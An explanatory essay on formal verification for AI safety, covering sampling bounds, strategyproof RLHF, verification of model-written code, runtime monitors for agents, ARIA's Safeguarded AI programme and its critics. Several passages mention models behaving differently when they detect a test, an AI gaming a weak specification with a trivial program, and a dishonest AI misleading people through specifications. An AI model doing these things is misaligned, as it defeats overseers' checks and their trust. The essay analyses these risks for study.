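Sampling can be used on a model of any size. If a model gives no harmful answers to 3,000 random prompts from normal use, we can be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than one such prompt in a thousand. The arithmetic is the same as for failure-free miles. For a service that answers 100 million prompts a day, this still allows almost 100,000 failures daily. The bound does not cover attackers who search for prompts that produce harmful answers, and it does not hold if the model behaves differently when it detects a test.

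*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says quantitative verification is currently neither common nor practical for frontier systems. It also lists ways around this, such as converting an algorithm a network has learned into ordinary code, or building systems from smaller verified components. Both would replace part of the large model with something easier to verify.

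### The incentives of the people who train it

Some guarantees concern the training procedure and do not depend on the network's size. Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare answers and the model learns to produce answers like the ones they prefer. People who know this may misreport their preferences to influence the model in their favor. A procedure is strategyproof if nobody can gain by misreporting.

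In a simplified case, five people want a chatbot's answers to be 200, 300, 400, 500 and 900 words long. If the developer uses the average, the answers will be 460 words long, but the fifth person can raise that to 900 by claiming to want 3,100. If the developer uses the median, the answers will be 400 words long, and no false report by the fifth person can make them longer.

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025), which Kwiatkowska co-wrote, shows that existing RLHF methods are not strategyproof. One strategic person among k can be enough to produce a substantially misaligned policy. The paper also proves that any strategyproof algorithm must do k times worse than the best policy in the worst case. Part of the reason, as in the example, is that the median ignores how strongly each person feels.

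Their own algorithm combines a median with pessimism, relying on low estimates where data are scarce. It is approximately strategyproof and converges to the best policy as the numbers of people and samples grow. This is consistent with the earlier theorem because the algorithm allows small gains from lying and needs data that cover the relevant cases well enough. It gives people less reason to lie about their preferences, but honest people can still make mistakes, and a model trained on accurate preferences can still behave badly on prompts unlike those in its training data.

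### Programs that a model writes

A program has an exact meaning, so a verifier can check it without analysing the model that wrote it. Much AI-written code is in Python, but the most mature verification tools are for other languages. Orvalho and Kwiatkowska's PyVeritas (2025) uses a language model to translate the Python program into C, then applies bounded model checking to the C code.

A bounded model checker unrolls every loop up to a fixed number of rounds and turns the program into a logical formula. A solver then looks for an input that violates an assertion, a condition the programmer wrote into the code. With a bound of ten rounds, the checker can miss an error that appears only in the eleventh, unless it also proves that the loop never gets that far.

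The translation weakens the guarantee more than the bound does. Python's integer division rounds down, so dividing −7 by 2 gives −4, while C's rounds towards zero and gives −3. Suppose a Python program halves integers this way and asserts that halving −x gives minus the result of halving x. If the language model translates the operation into C's division, the checker can prove the assertion for every x from −1,000 to 1,000, although the Python program violates it at x = 7.

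A language model may also correct a mistake in a program while translating it, so that the checker approves the corrected version while the mistake remains in the program that will run. *PastaLean* (2026) gives this as a reason to translate by fixed rules instead. Its translator converts Python into Lean, a language in which a small program called the kernel checks every step of a proof. The same rules translate the specification, which a developer or a model writes in Python. However, the rules don't cover all of Python, whereas a language model will attempt to translate any program.

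The two possible verdicts from PyVeritas therefore deserve different degrees of trust. The user can check a failing input by running the original program on it, but there is no equally simple way to check a report that the C program is safe. In Orvalho and Kwiatkowska's other study, renaming variables changed some models' predictions of what a program does, which is a reason not to assume that the translation is correct.

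Other teams verify code closer to what runs. In Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Lucas, Lynch and colleagues report that the language model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone undetected for years. The proofs cover the compiled code, which the processor executes, so a faulty compiler cannot invalidate them.

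Even a correct proof leaves out whatever the program depends on. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes fuzzing a verified version of zlib, a compression library, by running it on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. This revealed a buffer overflow, a type of memory error that attackers often exploit. The error was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that executes Lean programs, which the proof about zlib did not cover.

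### Plans and actions

An AI agent also produces plans and actions, such as sending a payment or deleting a file. To verify a plan, somebody first has to turn the user's instructions into a formula. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, finds that language models usually produce formulas with correct syntax but often with the wrong meaning. Suppose the instruction is not to delete any files before the backup has finished. A model might write

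G(delete → F backup)

This is a valid LTL formula, but it requires a backup after every deletion, so an agent that deletes the files first can satisfy it. A proof that the plan meets this formula would give the user false confidence.

According to the survey, runtime monitoring is the most mature approach and the only one with demonstrated use in production. A monitor checks each action before the agent carries it out, and looks only one or a few steps ahead. In one study of agents that carry out transactions, blocking most individually unsafe actions did not reliably lead to safe completion of the task. For example, after an agent closes a customer's old account, the monitor may block it from opening the new one, which leaves the customer without an account even if each of the monitor's decisions was right.

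### Guaranteed safe AI

In their position paper, Dalrymple and colleagues propose a more general design that avoids proving anything about the network's internal workings. It has three parts:

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings.
- A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

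Suppose an AI system proposes tomorrow's schedule for a power grid. The world model covers demand, weather, generators and lines, and the specification limits the probability of a blackout to one in a thousand. If the verifier proves that the schedule meets this limit, the grid uses it. Otherwise, a simpler backup controller takes over. The AI system can be any size because the verifier examines only the schedule. Abate's neural certificates divide the work in the same way between a learner and a checker, and only the checker has to be trusted.

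The design suits a grid schedule because a schedule is short and its effects follow known physical laws. A chatbot's written answer is also short, but its effects depend on who reads it and what they do next, so a world model for a general chatbot would have to predict human behaviour.

Dalrymple and colleagues compare advanced AI with critical infrastructure, which already has to meet high safety standards. They argue that above some level of risk or capability, developers should have to show that their systems are safe, with evidence strong enough to justify high confidence. They also expect that systems with guarantees could remain competitive with those without.

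### The change of course at Safeguarded AI

ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, which began in 2024, tried to put these ideas into practice. David Dalrymple, the position paper's first author, directed it. The programme aimed to show that frontier AI could do valuable work in critical industries under mathematical guarantees, and so to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a verifying "gatekeeper".

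In November 2025 the programme dropped its plan to fund a team to develop specialised AI for this purpose. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that frontier models were improving so fast that he expected many of the necessary abilities to arrive anyway. The £18 million set aside for the team, nearly a third of the programme's budget, went to tools for modelling and proof.

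The programme has also retreated considerably from its original goal. In the May 2026 version of its thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, its present director, Nora Ammann, acknowledges that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity, and is due to end in late 2027. Verified firewalls and operating systems would make the world harder for a hostile AI system to attack, but nobody would be obliged to put such a system behind a gatekeeper.

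Cybersecurity is a sensible place to start because software has precise rules and verification has worked there before. In HACMS, a DARPA programme, verified components withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. *Safeguarded AI* lists energy, transport and medical devices as later applications. It also includes reach-avoid supermartingales among the certificates its tools should support, and cites Abate's work on neural Lyapunov functions. His group's methods therefore fit Safeguarded AI's longer-term plans better than its first application, cybersecurity.

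*From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) describes Keystone, a project in the new phase whose team is building verified software for running large language models as a service. Several customers' queries often share one graphics processor, so a fault could expose one customer's data to another. A proof that the software keeps customers' data separate would rule out the leaks it covers, whichever model is running, but would not limit the model's answers to each customer.

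### The critics

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson criticizes the more ambitious proposals, which promise proofs about an AI system's effects on the physical world. He argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules for deriving such proofs. Even with complete rules, a prover would need accurate data on the present state of the world, and this would be very hard to obtain. In his view, engineers have understood these limits for decades, but leading advocates of formal verification for AI safety have mostly dismissed them.

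Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes a similar point about biology in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He estimates that one type of proposal would take the equivalent of a thousand years of progress in microbiology. He supports using AI to write verified software but does not regard it as a substitute for work on AI safety. He objects to building verified tools instead of generally capable AI, arguing that the tools will not be able to compete.

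In the comments under *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, a supporter of verification replied to Dickson that nobody needs to verify arbitrary systems, because engineers can design systems to be verifiable. This is a good answer for software. Programmers routinely write programs that provably halt, even though no program can decide, for every possible program, whether it halts. The answer is less convincing for biology, since engineers did not design the human body and cannot rebuild it to make proofs easier. Another commenter, who strongly supports code that comes with its own proof, still called the proposals Dickson criticises "wildly unrealistic".

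Dickson's argument also does not rule out every proof about the physical world. The sampling methods of Abate's group can bound a drone's chance of reaching its goal using representative samples of the noise, without a complete theory of air. How hard these samples are to get depends on the system. Turbulence around a drone is easy to sample, but the effects of releasing a new organism are not.

### What cheap proofs change

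The same supporter predicted that AI would prove theorems as well as a human PhD by 2026 and that many safety applications would follow. The first part has come true. In October 2026 the company Axiom Math released a complete computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of finite groups, which mathematicians use to describe symmetry. The original proof fills about 15,000 pages across more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), staff directed dozens of AI agents, which produced about 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days. That is about 1.8 million lines a day, far more than any team of people could read.

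Lean's kernel checks every step of the proof, so nobody has to read them all. A reader who trusts the kernel and its axioms needs to check only the statement of the theorem and the definitions it uses. The agents could be unreliable or even dishonest without making the result less certain. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues explain in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that the work also uncovered a problem in a published argument for one of the component theorems, and that the new proof takes another route.

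This weakens one of the oldest objections to formal verification, that it takes too much expert labour. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, expects AI coding agents to make it possible to verify many infrastructure components that could not be verified before. The change matters less for large neural networks, where experts' time was never the main obstacle. However long a prover can work, it still needs a property that is true, that someone can state and that has a proof of manageable length.

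Mathematics is also an unusually favourable case because experts agreed on what the theorem should say long before Axiom began. Most software has no such agreed statement. If a specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it, and an AI system rewarded for finding proofs may well find that program. The specification must also require that the output contain exactly the same items as the input. Dalrymple expects a proof checker's feedback to be much harder to exploit than ordinary tests, since a proof has to cover every case. That is true for a fixed specification, but not if the AI system also writes it.

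The accuracy of the world model is a separate problem. *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety* points out that a proof connects a program to its specification but does not connect the specification to the world. AI that writes proofs quickly can help indirectly, because an engineer could check a controller against a thousand versions of the world model, with different loads, delays and sensor faults, and find out which assumptions the result depends on. Somebody would still have to measure the real loads and delays, and faster proofs do not speed up physical measurements such as tyre tests.

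Ammann expects that as proofs become easier to produce, people will increasingly have to trust the specifications and assumptions behind them, and part of the programme aims to help people write and audit these. She leaves open how much of this work AI can do, because that depends on how reliable and well aligned the AI systems are. Lean's kernel rejects an invalid proof whoever wrote it, but it will accept a valid proof of a misleading specification. If people rely on AI to draft and explain their specifications, a dishonest system could do harm through a misleading specification or explanation.
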